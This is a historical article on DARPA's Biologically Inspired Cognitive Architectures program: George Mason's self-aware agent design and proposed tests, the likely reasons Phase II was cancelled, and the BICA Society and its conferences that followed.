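A mental state is a set of schema instances that the program attributes to one self, at one time and from one point of view. Its label identifies the point of view. I-Now holds what the agent currently perceives and thinks, I-Next what it expects to do, and I-Goal what it is trying to achieve. The active mental states make up working memory. When one becomes inactive, the program "freezes" it and moves it to episodic memory, so a memory of an event includes what the agent thought and intended at the time.

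For Samsonovich and De Jong, a self-aware mental state must have both a label and a token, "me-now", that refers to the self that has the state. Similar tokens, such as "me-previous", let one mental state refer to another. The program can then review its earlier reasoning from its current point of view, a form of metacognition.

The program represents other people in the same format as itself. A state labeled Boss-Now has the same structure as I-Now, but the program attributes its contents to the boss. The team followed simulationism, the view that people understand others by using their own minds as a model. Most earlier programs had followed the rival view, theory-theory, which holds that people reason about others from a theory of how minds work.

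Samsonovich and De Jong gave an example in which an agent protects a computer network and practices by attacking it. In one mental state, I-Pretend, the agent plays the hacker, while in another, I-Real, it watches the network and keeps track of what it is doing in I-Pretend. If a real hacker breaks in during practice, the agent can tell the two attacks apart. Samsonovich and De Jong admitted that game theory or ordinary machine learning could produce a defense that was as good or better. Without running a comparison, they argued that a person would first have to translate the problem into code for those methods, and that an agent with a self would have an advantage when something unexpected happened.

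Another of their examples applies the axioms to an agent that has to push a block to a target. After many random moves, the agent succeeds by luck. The program then goes back over the episode, assigns motives to moves that had none, and records a belief that it was following a plan all along. The memory is false, but the agent treats the invented plan as a hypothesis, tests it on new problems, and keeps, revises or rejects it. This is probably the best argument in the paper that a fictional self could be useful to a machine.

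### Cognitive maps

A cognitive map is a space in which distance reflects similarity of meaning. The idea goes back to *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map* (1978), by John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel, who also worked with Samsonovich on the self. In the architecture, a neural network modeled partly on the hippocampus holds the map, and points on it refer to schemas and mental states. The program can use the map to complete a memory from a partial cue, find a related idea nearby, or search for a path from one memory to another.

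The architecture has three kinds of map. Conceptual maps index schemas, and contextual maps index mental states. An emotional map, or value map, places items along three main dimensions: valence (good or bad), arousal (calming or exciting) and dominance (free or constrained).

To test whether a computer could construct a value map automatically, the team used dictionaries of synonyms and antonyms, and a self-organizing process gave each word a position in the space. The direction in which the words varied most corresponded to valence, with words such as "well", "support" and "improve" toward one end. The second and third directions corresponded to arousal and dominance. The first six directions were consistent across three languages. This is one of the few experimental results in the Air Force Research Laboratory report. Because the values came from dictionaries, an agent would still have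 to learn which situations were good or bad for it.

Size was another difficulty. Samsonovich and De Jong cited calculations showing that the number of maps such a network can store may be a thousand times smaller than the number of connections per neuron, so a network with 10,000 connections per neuron could hold only about ten maps. They thought supercomputers or special hardware might solve the problem.

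### The eight components

The building blocks fit into eight components. Samsonovich and De Jong had already listed all eight in 2005 and matched them to parts of the brain, so the team began Phase I with much of its design in place.

| Component | What it does | Proposed counterpart in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Holds the active mental states | Activity across most of the higher cortex |
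| Episodic memory | Stores inactive mental states, grouped into episodes | Connection strengths in the same areas, with the hippocampus and medial temporal lobe |
| Semantic memory | Stores the schemas | Medial temporal lobe and higher cortex |
| Procedural memory | Stores the primitives | Specialized cortex for the senses, speech and movement, and the cerebellum |
| Input-output buffer | Connects the system to its senses and actions | Visual, auditory and motor cortex |
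| Cognitive map | Indexes schemas and mental states by meaning and value | Hippocampus, amygdala and several other areas |
| Reward and punishment system | Supplies basic drives such as hunger, pain and pleasure | Dopamine system |
| Driving engine | Runs the other components and enforces the rules | No single system |

Activity often starts in the reward and punishment system. Hunger, for example, activates the schema for eating, and the program tries to place a copy of that schema in a suitable mental state. If it finds no suitable state, it creates one.

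The driving engine enforced the self axioms. The team hard-coded them there instead of writing them as schemas, so the agent presumably could not revise its basic beliefs about what a self is, although it could learn new concepts and even new ways of learning. The driving engine was conventional software, and it was the only component for which Samsonovich and De Jong could find no particular brain system. They did suggest that the hippocampus and the frontal lobe attribute experiences to a self.

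### Offering the boss a ride

The team illustrated the design with a short conversation between a boss and an agent that has driven him around a virtual city. As the boss gets out, he says he will take a train and tells the agent it may go home but should remember to fill the tank. The agent agrees and asks whether he needs a ride to the station. He declines because he likes to walk, and they say goodbye.

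The interesting part is the offer, since the boss has not asked for a ride. The program arrives at it in these steps:

1. *Hearing the boss.* The boss's words enter I-Now. The program identifies the speaker and creates Boss-Now, which contains his two wishes for the agent and his plan to take a train.
2. *Simulating the boss.* The program creates Boss-Goal, in which the agent is home with a full tank and the boss is on a train. It also creates Boss-Next, in which he hears "OK" and has to get to the station, either by walking or by riding with the agent.
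3. *Having ideas.* The agent has a built-in aim, I-Meta-Goal, which is to make the boss happy, and I-Meta contains the aim of helping him achieve his goal. Three ideas appear in I-Now: go home, fill the tank and offer a ride. I-Goal contains only the first two, being home and having a full tank.
4. *Imagining.* I-Imagined1 represents driving home, I-Imagined2 filling the tank and I-Imagined3 offering the ride. A fourth state, I-Imag4, represents actually giving it. I-Imagined2 has no location at first. The conceptual map connects filling the tank with a gas pump and the pump with a gas station, and the agent has seen only one station in the city.
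5. *Planning.* The program arranges some of these states in a sequence called the working scenario. I-Next now contains the acknowledgment, the offer and the intention to drive to the gas station. I-Imag4 remains a possible branch that depends on the boss's answer.
6. *Speaking.* The agent says "OK" and makes the offer, and the labels shift. I-Previous becomes I-Past and goes to episodic memory, while I-Now becomes I-Previous. I-Next splits in two, and one half becomes the new I-Now. I-Imagined2 becomes I-Subgoal, and I-Meta takes over the working scenario.
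7. *Hearing the answer.* The boss declines, so the program cancels the idea of the ride. A general schema for conversation calls for "Bye", and the labels shift once more.

In this example, the labels let the program represent the boss's plan without adopting it, and represent giving a ride without recording that this has happened. They also let it remember later that it made an offer the boss refused. All of this is self-awareness in the BICA sense, and some of it is metacognition.

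The example also assumes that the program can understand ordinary English, take into account that a train passenger must first get to a station, and pick out a ride as helpful from everything else it could offer. The team presented the conversation as hypothetical and asked what it would take to implement it. The steps are therefore a specification, not evidence that a program had worked out the offer for itself.

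### The mirror test and other proposed tests

In *Computational Assessment of the 'Magic' of Human Cognition* (2006), Samsonovich, Ascoli and De Jong had already considered how to evaluate such a system. They used "magic" to mean the most general human abilities that computers still could not reproduce. They wanted tests in which poor vision or clumsy movement would not hide an agent's understanding, whereas the Cognitive Decathlon deliberately included both seeing and moving.

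For self-awareness, the team proposed a video game. The player has to escape from a maze with one exit on the left and one on the right. A guard stands behind a glass wall. On each turn the player and the guard step left or right at the same time, so neither sees the other's move first. With practice, the player can learn to predict the guard and reach an exit first almost every time.

From the middle of the game onward, the guard is sometimes absent, and the figure behind the glass is the player's own reflection, which looks exactly like the guard. The player knows there are two situations but knows nothing about the second except that it looks the same as the first. A reflection copies every move, so no trick can get the player to the exit ahead of it. But it does not stop anyone, so the player only has to walk to the exit, and the reflection disappears.

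Ordinary mirror tests require children or animals to recognize what they see, which children can do at around 18 months, according to Amir and colleagues. In the George Mason version, recognizing a face or a mirror does not help, and the player must notice that the other figure's movements depend entirely on the player's own. In a preliminary study, most of the undergraduates who played succeeded within 10 to 20 trials. The team did not report the number of students or any score for the architecture.

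A high score would have been hard to interpret in any case. If the guard moves left or right at random, it has a 1 in 32 chance of matching the player five times in a row, so a program could count matches and head for the exit after five. A guard that tried to follow the player would match more often, so the program would need a longer count. Discovering this rule without help would be an achievement, but it would not require nine axioms about a self. The team recognized the general problem and wanted evaluators to look inside each architecture to see how it had solved a test.

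The other proposed tests had more elaborate stories:

- *Episodic memory.* An agent investigating a crime recalls seeing a suspect drive away from the scene ten minutes before it happened. This looks like an alibi. The agent should then remember a traffic jam on the road toward the scene and realize that the suspect may have been taking a detour.
- *Understanding other minds.* Three gunfighters have one deadly shot each. Survivors win, but if nobody dies, everyone loses. The team's hint is to shoot into the air, presumably because a player with an empty gun is no longer a threat, and the other two then have more reason to shoot each other.
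- *Cognitive growth.* An agent learns its way around a maze during a treasure hunt. Later it watches a police officer chase a fugitive into the maze and has to tell a second officer which entrance to use.
- *Cheating on an exam.* An agent that has solved one of the tests has to help a friend by mentioning a single concept, which must not give away the whole solution.

The team suggested combining the scores with the statistical method that psychologists use to derive a general factor of intelligence. It also considered asking participants whether they perceived the agent as a living being, but they could say yes even if the agent had no model of itself.

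### What the team built

The team specified the whole architecture in its final report and in a design document written in a standard software notation. It also wrote prototypes of the core components: schema creation, matching and binding; working, episodic and semantic memory; the cognitive maps; the input-output buffer; and the driving engine. A CD that came with the report contained movies of the prototype running test scenarios.

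The list of prototypes does not include procedural memory or the reward and punishment system. The only mental states it includes are I-Now, I-Next and I-Past. It omits Boss-Now, I-Meta and the imagined states, which the conversation about the ride mostly depends on. The team may have named only a few examples, but the written report contains no evidence that the prototype could simulate another person.

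In its summary, the team called the result "a robust cognitive system capable of significant cognitive growth", but it offered little evidence for this. The prototype showed that the main parts could run together, and the team reported that moving the agent to an indoor setting caused no new difficulties. The team gave no measurements of how much the system learned or how it coped with surprises. It had analyzed some of the harder test problems to make sure that the design could handle them, but reported no results from running the architecture on any of its proposed tests.

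In Phase II, the architecture would have become the upper level of a larger system. The team had discussed how to connect the parts with the groups at Maryland and Hughes Research Laboratories, whose designs dealt more with perception and movement. The self-aware unit would have monitored everything important that the larger system sensed, thought and did, and could have guided or vetoed its actions. It would also have taken over when a problem required memory of past episodes or an understanding of other people. The team expected no significant problems in joining the parts, but DARPA never funded the attempt.

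## Why did DARPA end the program after its first phase?

DARPA did not publicly announce that it had ended BICA. The news came out in a New Jersey newspaper, The Star-Ledger, on March 15, 2007. Coughlin (2007), in *A quiet death for bold project to map the mind*, reported that the agency had set aside about $9.5 million for Phase I, or a little over $1 million per team on average. Phase II, which would have lasted five years and cost $50 million to $100 million, never began.

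Rumors of the cancellation had reached participants late in 2006, and in March they still had no official word. "All we know is it's dead," Gluck told Coughlin. DARPA's website was still inviting proposals for Phase II. Gunning confirmed the cancellation in an e-mail to the newspaper: "DARPA has decided to not pursue BICA phase 2." He gave no reason, and Coughlin's requests to interview him failed.

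A blogger reposted Coughlin's article in full on March 19. The Kurzweil Library (2007) published a summary under the same title that day. The summary matches the repost, including a quotation from O'Reilly, so the repost is probably an accurate copy.

O'Reilly called the decision "pretty devastating" and compared the program to the Manhattan and Apollo projects. He planned to continue studying vision and navigation with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, using Navy money. Gluck was looking for other federal funds for his work on memory circuits. Laird, who had hoped to study how emotions shape decisions, said the ambitious part had been to look at how the pieces of the brain fit together. That part had no other sponsor, and Gluck and O'Reilly thought only DARPA would pay for work on such a scale.

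### The conflicting report of August 2007

Five months after Gunning's e-mail, Route Fifty described Phase II as "now under way" and said that DARPA was seeking teams to build and test the designs. The March report is better evidence because it quotes a written statement by the official who ran the program, while Route Fifty named no official confirming that Phase II was going ahead. The outdated notice on DARPA's website may explain the mistake, since a reporter who relied on it would have written much the same thing.

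DARPA could have revived the program between March and August, but its budget documents make this very unlikely. The agency describes its programs to Congress each February, and lists BICA's work as "Bio-Inspired Cognition". In DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet (R-2 Exhibit)* (2007), published a month before Coughlin's article, that entry lists only finished work, namely some research on algorithms, a set of architectures and the Cognitive Decathlon, while the neighboring programs all have future plans. DARPA's sheet for 2008 has no entry for Bio-Inspired Cognition. Mueller also states that DARPA funded nothing after Phase I.

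DARPA's sheets for 2005 and 2006 also included a plan to use the new tests to compare brain-inspired systems with traditional AI. By 2007 that comparison was no longer on the list. DARPA had paid for the designs and for a way to test them, but it ended the program before anyone could find out whether the biological approach worked better.

### "Changing priorities"

The only official explanation came from Jan Walker, a DARPA spokeswoman, who cited "changing priorities" without saying what they were. She told Coughlin that the agency was always starting and stopping programs, and that it reviewed them every 18 months and based its decisions on technical progress and available resources.

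Walker had used almost the same words three years earlier, when DARPA dropped LifeLog, a project to record a person's whole life in a searchable form. *LIFELOG DEAD* (2004) reports that the only reason she gave was "a change in priorities". Researchers close to LifeLog did not know why it had ended either. The phrase could describe almost any cancellation, so it does little to explain why DARPA ended BICA.

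Her mention of resources is easier to check. DARPA was losing money for cognitive computing at the time. CRA's *Senate Appropriators Target Cognitive Computing, IT Research Again* (2006) reports that the Senate Appropriations Committee voted in July 2006 to cut the agency's request for this work from $220 million to $149 million. Congress eventually cut about $41 million. Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA Funding Dropping Due to New Program Structure* relays a report that Pentagon comptrollers had also cut about $300 million, a tenth of DARPA's budget, because the agency was spending too slowly.

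A spokeswoman told Coughlin that DARPA was trimming only $300,000 from its cognitive programs for fiscal 2008. This matches the published drop from 2007 to 2008 but understates the change. A year earlier, DARPA had expected $227.6 million for these programs in 2008, and it now expected $179.7 million.

BICA's own part of the budget escaped the cuts at first. The Senate committee had aimed $60 million of its reduction at another line, which paid for the Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL), software meant to help commanders and their staffs with information and routine work. DARPA then lowered that line by exactly $30 million. BICA shared a different line, Foundational Learning Technology, with two programs on machine learning:

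| Budget line, fiscal 2007 | Planned in February 2006 | Planned in February 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Cognitive Systems (PAL) | $63.0 million | $33.0 million |
| Foundational Learning Technology (including BICA) | $33.1 million | $33.1 million |

Congress did not close BICA by removing its funds. In February 2007, when DARPA no longer had plans for BICA, it still expected BICA's old budget line to grow to $46.5 million by 2009. A year later, it reported the 2007 money for the two surviving programs separately, and the two figures add up to the original $33.1 million. Some of this may have paid for the end of Phase I, since George Mason's grant ran until August 2007.

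The cuts may still have mattered indirectly. Phase II would have cost $10 million to $20 million a year, or 30 to 60 percent of the budget line, leaving less for the other two programs. DARPA would have had to favor BICA over them while its plans for cognitive computing as a whole were shrinking. It favored the other two instead, so the spokeswoman's vague phrase was probably accurate.

DARPA also canceled a related program, Architectures for Cognitive Information Processing, which was developing computer hardware for cognitive software. The agency claimed that early simulations of this hardware had improved performance more than a hundredfold. Good technical results were evidently not enough to save a program, so BICA's cancellation is weak evidence that anyone was disappointed with its designs.

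### Pressure for military results

Coughlin reported that some academics and Pentagon observers had a wider complaint about DARPA under Anthony Tether, its director since 2001. They suspected that the agency was moving away from basic research toward faster projects for the troops in Iraq and Afghanistan. Tether maintained that DARPA served both needs, and Kei Koizumi, a budget analyst at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, had seen no convincing data that it had shifted either way. Critics also called Tether a micromanager who got in the way of freewheeling research, while his defenders credited him with keeping the agency honest and taking it into biology.

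None of these people was explaining the decision on BICA in particular. But Tether's testimony to Congress six days after Coughlin's article, *Statement by Dr. Tony Tether* (2007), gives the complaint some support. He said that DARPA had renamed its "Cognitive Computing" effort "Increasing the Tooth to Tail Ratio". The "tooth" is the fighting force and the "tail" is everyone who supports it. He said the purpose was to get a larger share of the military into the fight.

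His main example of cognitive computing was PAL, which had doubled its performance on a formal test in a year and was about to go into an Army command system. He quoted an officer back from Iraq who thought PAL could save countless hours of routine work. He did not mention BICA in this part of his testimony. One of the two programs that had shared BICA's budget line was also working on specific military tasks, namely planning air operations and medical logistics.

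BICA had produced nothing similar. Phase I had yielded designs, prototypes and models of single abilities, and Phase II would have taken another five years. A director who wanted to tell Congress about useful software had an obvious reason to prefer PAL. The documents support this explanation best, but it is an inference from what DARPA kept.

This explanation also has limits, because DARPA went on paying for research with no immediate use. In the same budget sheet that omitted BICA, the agency proposed looking for a single "cortical algorithm", a simple procedure that might account for much of the structure of the brain's outer layer. By 2009 it wanted to build a general-purpose program that would start with no knowledge of its environment and learn its structure. This was not a short-term military project, and it was close to Granger's idea of an instruction set for the brain. DARPA had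 lost interest in designing a whole mind from its parts, but it still saw the brain as a model.

### Was it too ambitious?

The most often repeated explanation is that BICA tried to do too much, a claim that seems to have grown stronger as it was retold. In Coughlin's article, Gluck said only that it was "hard to know at the outset if it was too ambitious". The next day, a blog item summarizing the article, *DARPA Ends Brain Reverse Engineering Project* (2007), mentioned "speculation" that DARPA had concluded it was. By 2009, Wikipedia stated that DARPA had "reportedly" cancelled Phase II for this reason. The blog post *Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA)* quoted Wikipedia and went further, stating that it had become clear that "the whole idea was unfeasible". None of these later accounts added a statement from DARPA or a technical finding.

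The same post gives a reason for doubt, because the blogger thought a newer DARPA program, Physical Intelligence, was even more ambitious than BICA. It was supposed to "demonstrate the first intelligence engineered from first principles". DARPA started it two years later, so the agency was not avoiding ambitious programs in general.

Conscious Entities (2007), a blog on the philosophy of mind, gave a more specific version of the argument, suggesting that someone at DARPA might have realized how hard it would be to move from design to implementation. The blog argued that it is easy to draw an attractive plan of a mind and leave the real problems inside black boxes. It added that nobody could say clearly what human cognition is for, whereas the Apollo engineers always knew what they had to deliver.

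The George Mason team's conversation between the agent and the boss illustrates the point about black boxes, since the team took an understanding of English for granted. They would have had to build that ability in Phase II. The criticism is good, but the blogger was guessing at DARPA's thinking and had no inside information.

O'Reilly conceded to Coughlin that progress would have been hard to measure, because it is not obvious how to test whether software is learning and adapting to new situations. One idea was to train a program on one video game and grade it on a different one.

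The decathlon, the tests DARPA had paid Mueller's group for, measured mainly component skills, and a team that knew the events in advance could prepare for them. But the agency had told Congress that it would judge the program by how well the systems dealt with novel situations. O'Reilly was therefore describing a weakness in the program's central measure of success. He did not claim that DARPA had cancelled Phase II because of it, but Walker's remark about reviewing "technical progress" makes this at least plausible.

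### Unease about autonomous weapons

Conscious Entities also raised the possibility that DARPA had become uneasy about "granting lethal hardware a mind of its own". It argued that a machine that can make sensible new decisions when a plan fails can also go out of control.

There is no evidence that this worry led DARPA to cancel the program, and some evidence that it didn't, though the worry is reasonable and Gluck had spoken of replacing soldiers on the battlefield. DARPA's 2007 budget sheet also covers a program to make robotic vehicles that would learn to cross difficult terrain and make "intelligent decisions". The agency listed "active battle" among their uses and planned to raise the program's funding from $11.9 million in 2006 to $19.2 million in 2008. If autonomy had frightened DARPA's managers, this program would have been a more natural one to stop.

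### Did consciousness have anything to do with it?

Nobody who commented on the cancellation in 2007, including Gunning, Walker and the three scientists Coughlin quoted, named consciousness or self-awareness as a reason. Conscious Entities did not either, despite its greater interest in the subject. Its remark about a machine with "a mind of its own" concerned control and did not suggest that the machine would feel anything.

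The silence is evidence against the idea that DARPA publicly rejected machine consciousness, or that the researchers believed they had lost their funding because of such claims. Officials disclosed almost nothing about their reasons, so what they discussed in private is unknown. It is also hard to read the cancellation as a judgment on self-awareness, because DARPA stopped the work of all eight teams, including Maryland's, whose design did not depend on a model of the self.

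The budget sheets offer a little more evidence. In February 2007, with BICA's plans already gone, DARPA still promised Congress systems "with facilities for self-awareness" that would "know what they are doing". Officials who considered "self-awareness" an embarrassment could easily have removed it then. DARPA removed both phrases from the corresponding statement in February 2008.

DARPA still wanted part of the ability itself. PAL was meant to examine its own behavior and learn from it, and military systems were meant to "reflect" on whether they could carry out a task. These are forms of metacognition, but DARPA described them by what they would do for a user. The agency may have grown tired of the grander vocabulary, or someone may simply have shortened the text.

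### What the agencies funded next

In 2008, DARPA began funding SyNAPSE (Systems of Neuromorphic Adaptive Plastic Scalable Electronics), a program to build electronic hardware with an architecture like that of a mammal's brain. That November, IBM and its partners received $4.9 million, and a group led by HRL Laboratories received $5.9 million. Together, the two awards slightly exceeded the cost of BICA's Phase I. Unlike BICA, SyNAPSE continued to its next phase, and DARPA added $26.8 million.

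SyNAPSE's backers also hoped for intelligent robots eventually, but the immediate task was much narrower. A team had to produce chips with artificial neurons and synapses, without having to explain how memory, language and emotion combine in one mind. Progress was also easier to measure, since an engineer can count the neurons on a chip and record how much power it uses.

The intelligence agencies took up the software side. From about 2011, their research organization, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), ran the Integrated Cognitive-Neuroscience Architectures for Understanding Sensemaking (ICArUS) program. Sensemaking is the process by which an intelligence analyst forms explanations for scattered and uncertain reports, judges how likely each explanation is and revises them as new reports arrive. ICArUS teams built brain-based models of this process and tried to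 reproduce the biases people show in it.

Like BICA, ICArUS combined psychology and neuroscience in one architecture, but it was limited to one kind of reasoning. Researchers could give the same problems to people and to a model and compare the answers. Mueller had wanted to do roughly the same across the abilities of a two-year-old.

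## How did a cancelled program become a scientific society?

After DARPA withdrew, researchers who wanted to design a whole mind had no sponsor. In November 2008, about twenty months after the cancellation became public, some of them held a symposium under the program's name. The organizers later described the symposium series as a follow-up to the "abruptly terminated" program.

### The 2008 symposium

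The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) holds several small symposia side by side each fall. The BICA symposium was one of seven that met in Arlington, Virginia, on November 7–9. Samsonovich, who had helped design George Mason's self-aware architecture, chaired it. He and Mueller, whose group had devised the Cognitive Decathlon, wrote the preface to the symposium's papers.

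The other links to DARPA's teams were fairly thin. The page *AAAI Fall Symposium 2008* in dblp, a database of computer science publications, lists 50 papers, 19 of them only a page long. At least four had an author who had worked on the program: Samsonovich, Mueller, Ascoli and O'Reilly. O'Reilly presented an architecture called SAL with Christian Lebiere, John Anderson and two others. There may have been more such papers, since the names of many team members were never widely published. Eyal Amir and Michael Anderson, who had helped write the report on DARPA's 2004 workshop on self-aware systems, also contributed short papers. The symposium took its name, subject and leaders from DARPA, but most authors had no known connection with the program.

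Samsonovich and Mueller opened their *Preface* (2008) by complaining that AI engineers were replacing human abilities one at a time, using intelligent traffic lights in place of traffic police and robot vacuum cleaners in place of housemaids. They said each solution was expensive and none would work in an unexpected situation. They wanted a machine that would set its own learning goals and need less and less human help as it grew. To build one, researchers would have to find the "critical mass" of abilities that could start this growth and a "ladder" of goals for the machine to climb. They would measure success by how quickly the cost of each new human-level ability fell.

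Beal, Bello and colleagues (2009) report in *AAAI 2008 Fall Symposia Reports* that the first discussion panel could not work out what existing machines lacked. A child can be born without almost any of the abilities that seem vital and still learn to communicate like an adult, while robots that see, act and talk do not develop as a child does. On the third day, Roger Azevedo suggested self-regulated learning, in which students plan, monitor and adjust their own studying. Daniel Oblinger proposed a "brain seed", a growing system that starts with a few basic drives such as curiosity. The participants rejected the Turing test as a criterion of success and recommended measuring how well a system's learning scales up.

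Beal and colleagues wrote that a clear view of a roadmap had begun to emerge by the end of the meeting. This is probably Samsonovich's judgment, since he was a coauthor and had chaired the meeting. It seems generous, because the participants had two suggestions for a missing ingredient and no evidence yet that either would work.

According to the same account, the DARPA program aimed to capture "the magic of human cognition", and its participants needed almost a year to understand that this magic was the human ability to learn. The account adds, "Ironically, soon after this enlightenment, the program was terminated." But "magic" was the George Mason team's word, and DARPA's own list of functions covered much more than learning. One team's interest in cognitive growth had become the main stated aim of the new meetings.

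### Four views and a funding panel

The second symposium took place at the same hotel on November 5–7, 2009. According to its call for papers, which Conscious Robots posted, the meeting was "not about the closed DARPA program or its successors" and was not a forum for funding opportunities, though such elements might be present "to some extent".

Funding came up, and one panel included representatives of the National Science Foundation, the European Commission and the Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education. dblp's *AAAI Fall Symposium 2009* listing has 49 papers, including one by Carol O'Donnell and Jonathan Levy on the grants the institute offered to cognitive and computer scientists.

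Education may have looked like a promising new source of money, since a tutoring program had obvious users and required much less than building a whole mind. In 2008, Samsonovich presented the Cognitive Constructor, a program meant to help students regulate their own learning. Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor Alexei V. Samsonovich* lists De Jong, who had worked with him on the DARPA grant, among his partners on this project.

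*Reports on the AAAI 2009 Fall Symposia* (Azevedo, Bench-Capon and colleagues, 2010) called BICA the most popular of that year's seven symposia. It described the field as a set of communities that had spoken different languages and ignored each other. To get them talking, Lebiere chaired a panel of 16 people, including Laird, Baars and the neural-network theorist Stephen Grossberg. The panel drew up a table matching the parts of one architecture to those of another.

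The panelists held four views of what the field was for:

- *Computational neuroscience.* Grossberg wanted models that explain in detail how the brain works in an unpredictable world, preferably using many copies of one simple circuit.
- *Cognitive modeling.* Researchers who used ACT-R wanted to predict human behavior and the thinking behind it. Their models had to fit brain scans only at a large scale.
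- *Artificial intelligence.* Others wanted machines that could outperform people at useful work, however little they resembled a brain.
- *Machine consciousness.* This group wanted "conscious" artifacts that could become useful members of society. The artifacts had to share human values and ways of learning, but needed to copy the nervous system only where this was vital for progress.

Antonio Chella, who studied conscious robots, argued that no single laboratory could achieve the last of these goals. He called for many American and European laboratories and funding agencies to work together, as they had on the space programs and the collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. O'Reilly had similarly compared DARPA's BICA to Apollo. According to Azevedo and colleagues, however, many agencies thought that researchers still understood little about human-level intelligence and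 could make only incremental progress. The participants wanted to change the agencies' minds with a realistic plan, but there is no sign that any of the three agencies on the panel later funded such a project.

### The founding of the society

The BICA Society held its first annual meeting in Washington on November 13–14, 2010, alongside the AAAI symposia but no longer as one of them. Samsonovich edited the proceedings with Chella, Kamilla Jóhannsdóttir and Ben Goertzel, who was developing OpenCog, an architecture for general intelligence.

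*Introducing the BICA Society*, a short paper in the proceedings, describes a nonprofit organization for promoting research across disciplines. The society particularly wanted a "unifying, generally accepted framework" for designing, describing and building human-level cognitive architectures. This was a sensible aim for a field whose members had only just begun to compare their designs, but it was very different from that of DARPA, which had asked for working systems.

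In the preface to *Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures 2010* (Samsonovich, Jóhannsdóttir and colleagues, 2010), the editors acknowledged that the name came from DARPA but stated that the agency had no connection with the society. They noted that many of the papers went beyond DARPA's original vision, and admitted that the practical abilities of existing systems were "relatively undeveloped".

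The Kurzweil Library's *BICA-2010* (2010) announced that the meeting would unite four schools of thought. The first three were the same as in 2009, but "human-like learners" had replaced machine consciousness as the fourth. The term meant artificial minds that people can understand intuitively and that learn like humans, from humans and for human needs.

The organizers may only have renamed the school, because the goals in the 2009 description also included human values and humanlike learning. They did write of "intelligent and even conscious agents" in the preface. But a researcher who read only the announcement would not have learned that one of the four groups wanted to build conscious machines.

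### The conferences and the journal

The conference left the Washington area in 2012 and has moved almost every year since. The table combines the places listed by the BICA Society with the volumes dblp lists under *Annual International Conference on Brain-Inspired Cognitive Architectures for Artificial Intelligence*, which end in 2022.

| Year | Place | Proceedings |
|---|---|---|
| 2008, 2009 | Arlington, Virginia | AAAI Press |
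| 2010, 2011 | Washington, D.C., and Arlington | IOS Press |
| 2012 | Palermo | Springer |
| 2013 | Kiev | No volume listed |
| 2014 | Cambridge, Massachusetts | Elsevier |
| 2015 | Lyon | Elsevier |
| 2016 | New York | Elsevier |
| 2017 | Moscow | Elsevier |
| 2018 | Prague | Elsevier |
| 2019 | Seattle | Springer |
| 2020 | Natal, Brazil (online) | Elsevier |
| 2021 | Kyoto and Vienna | No volume listed |
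| 2022 | Guadalajara | Elsevier |
| 2023 | Ningbo, China | After dblp's list ends |
| 2024 | Seattle | After dblp's list ends |
| 2025 | Puerto Vallarta, Mexico | Springer planned |
| 2026 | Mérida, Mexico (planned) | Springer planned |

The society's latest call for papers gives 2024 as the year for both the Seattle and Puerto Vallarta meetings. The Puerto Vallarta date is a mistake, since the society's *BICA 2025* invited people there for August 2025.

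The society claims "steady growth in popularity" but gives no attendance figures. Paper counts are a rough guide to the size of the early meetings, and they rose somewhat, from 50 in 2008 and 49 in 2009 to 66 in the 376-page Palermo volume, *Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures 2012* (Chella, Pirrone and colleagues, 2012). However, many of the 2008 papers were one-page abstracts.

For the 2011 volume, reviewers accepted 83 percent of the papers and abstracts. That rate suited a society trying to bring rival schools together, and Conscious Robots' copy of the 2009 call had already described a working seminar where people would discuss new ideas. But it makes publication there only weak evidence that other experts found a paper convincing. In 2025 the society advertised that the conference was rated B4, near the bottom of the scale, in Qualis, a Brazilian system for ranking places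 to publish.

For a time, the community also had its own journal, Elsevier's *Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures*. It started in 2012, according to HK-dir's entry for it in a Norwegian register of publications, and the latest papers that Researcher.Life lists for it are from October 2018. Papers from the conferences then went to another Elsevier journal, *Cognitive Systems Research*, which has a wider range of readers and now devotes two special issues a year to the subject.

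The conference's name changed at about the same time. The 2019 proceedings still used "Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures", while the 2020 proceedings used "Brain-Inspired Cognitive Architectures for Artificial Intelligence". The new name narrowed the source of inspiration from biology to the brain and gave artificial intelligence as the purpose. It never fully replaced the old name. The 2025 call used both, and the 2026 call went back to "Biologically Inspired" for the conference.

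The seventeenth meeting was due to take place at the Marist University of Mérida in September 2026, in person and online. EasyChair's *All CFPs for "agi"*, a list of calls for papers, first gave a submission deadline of April 15, which the organizers moved to May 16 and then to June 15. The documents available in early October 2026 are all calls for papers, and none confirms that the meeting took place. The Springer volume, planned for November, would at least show which papers the organizers had accepted.

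### A few organizers and a moving center

Samsonovich has been the main figure throughout. Underline, a website that hosts conference talks, calls him the society's founding president. He edited or coedited nine of the eleven volumes in dblp's list, all except Palermo in 2012 and Lyon in 2015. The society does not seem to have published a list of its other officers, so it is hard to tell who makes its decisions or whether its members elect them.

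Alexei Samsonovich became a professor at the National Research Nuclear University (MEPhI) in Moscow in 2015, according to the university's staff page, *Samsonovich Alexei Vladimir*. He also headed its BICA laboratory. The conference was held in Moscow in 2017. Samsonovich and Valentin Klimov coedited the 2016, 2017 and 2020 volumes.

The organizing work has since shifted toward Mexico. Félix Ramos of CINVESTAV, a Mexican research center, edited the 2022 volume with Samsonovich, and that year's meeting was in Guadalajara. In 2025, Ramos and Antonio Cervantes of the University of Guadalajara were the only two contacts for authors. The 2026 call lists them again, along with Samsonovich and Tingting Liu of Ningbo University. Ningbo hosted the 2023 meeting.

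The conference has therefore depended on a few people who could find it a host. It survived its founder's move to Russia and a year online because they were willing to take turns. This reliance on a few people also makes the list of countries in the table a poor guide to the size of the community in each.

### Who paid for the meetings

According to the BICA Society's 2025 registration page, *Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures*, authors had to pay a separate full fee for each accepted paper, plus a charge for every page over 25 in a Springer paper. People without a paper could attend online for free. Authors, or more likely their universities and grants, were thus an important source of income for the society.

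Hosts and donors also provided support. Microsoft's main campus near Seattle was the venue in 2019, and the University of Guadalajara provided the venue in 2025. In 2011, Chris Poulin supported a panel on the road to human-level AI through a donation from the company Patterns and Predictions. The society does not appear to publish its accounts, so its budget is unknown.

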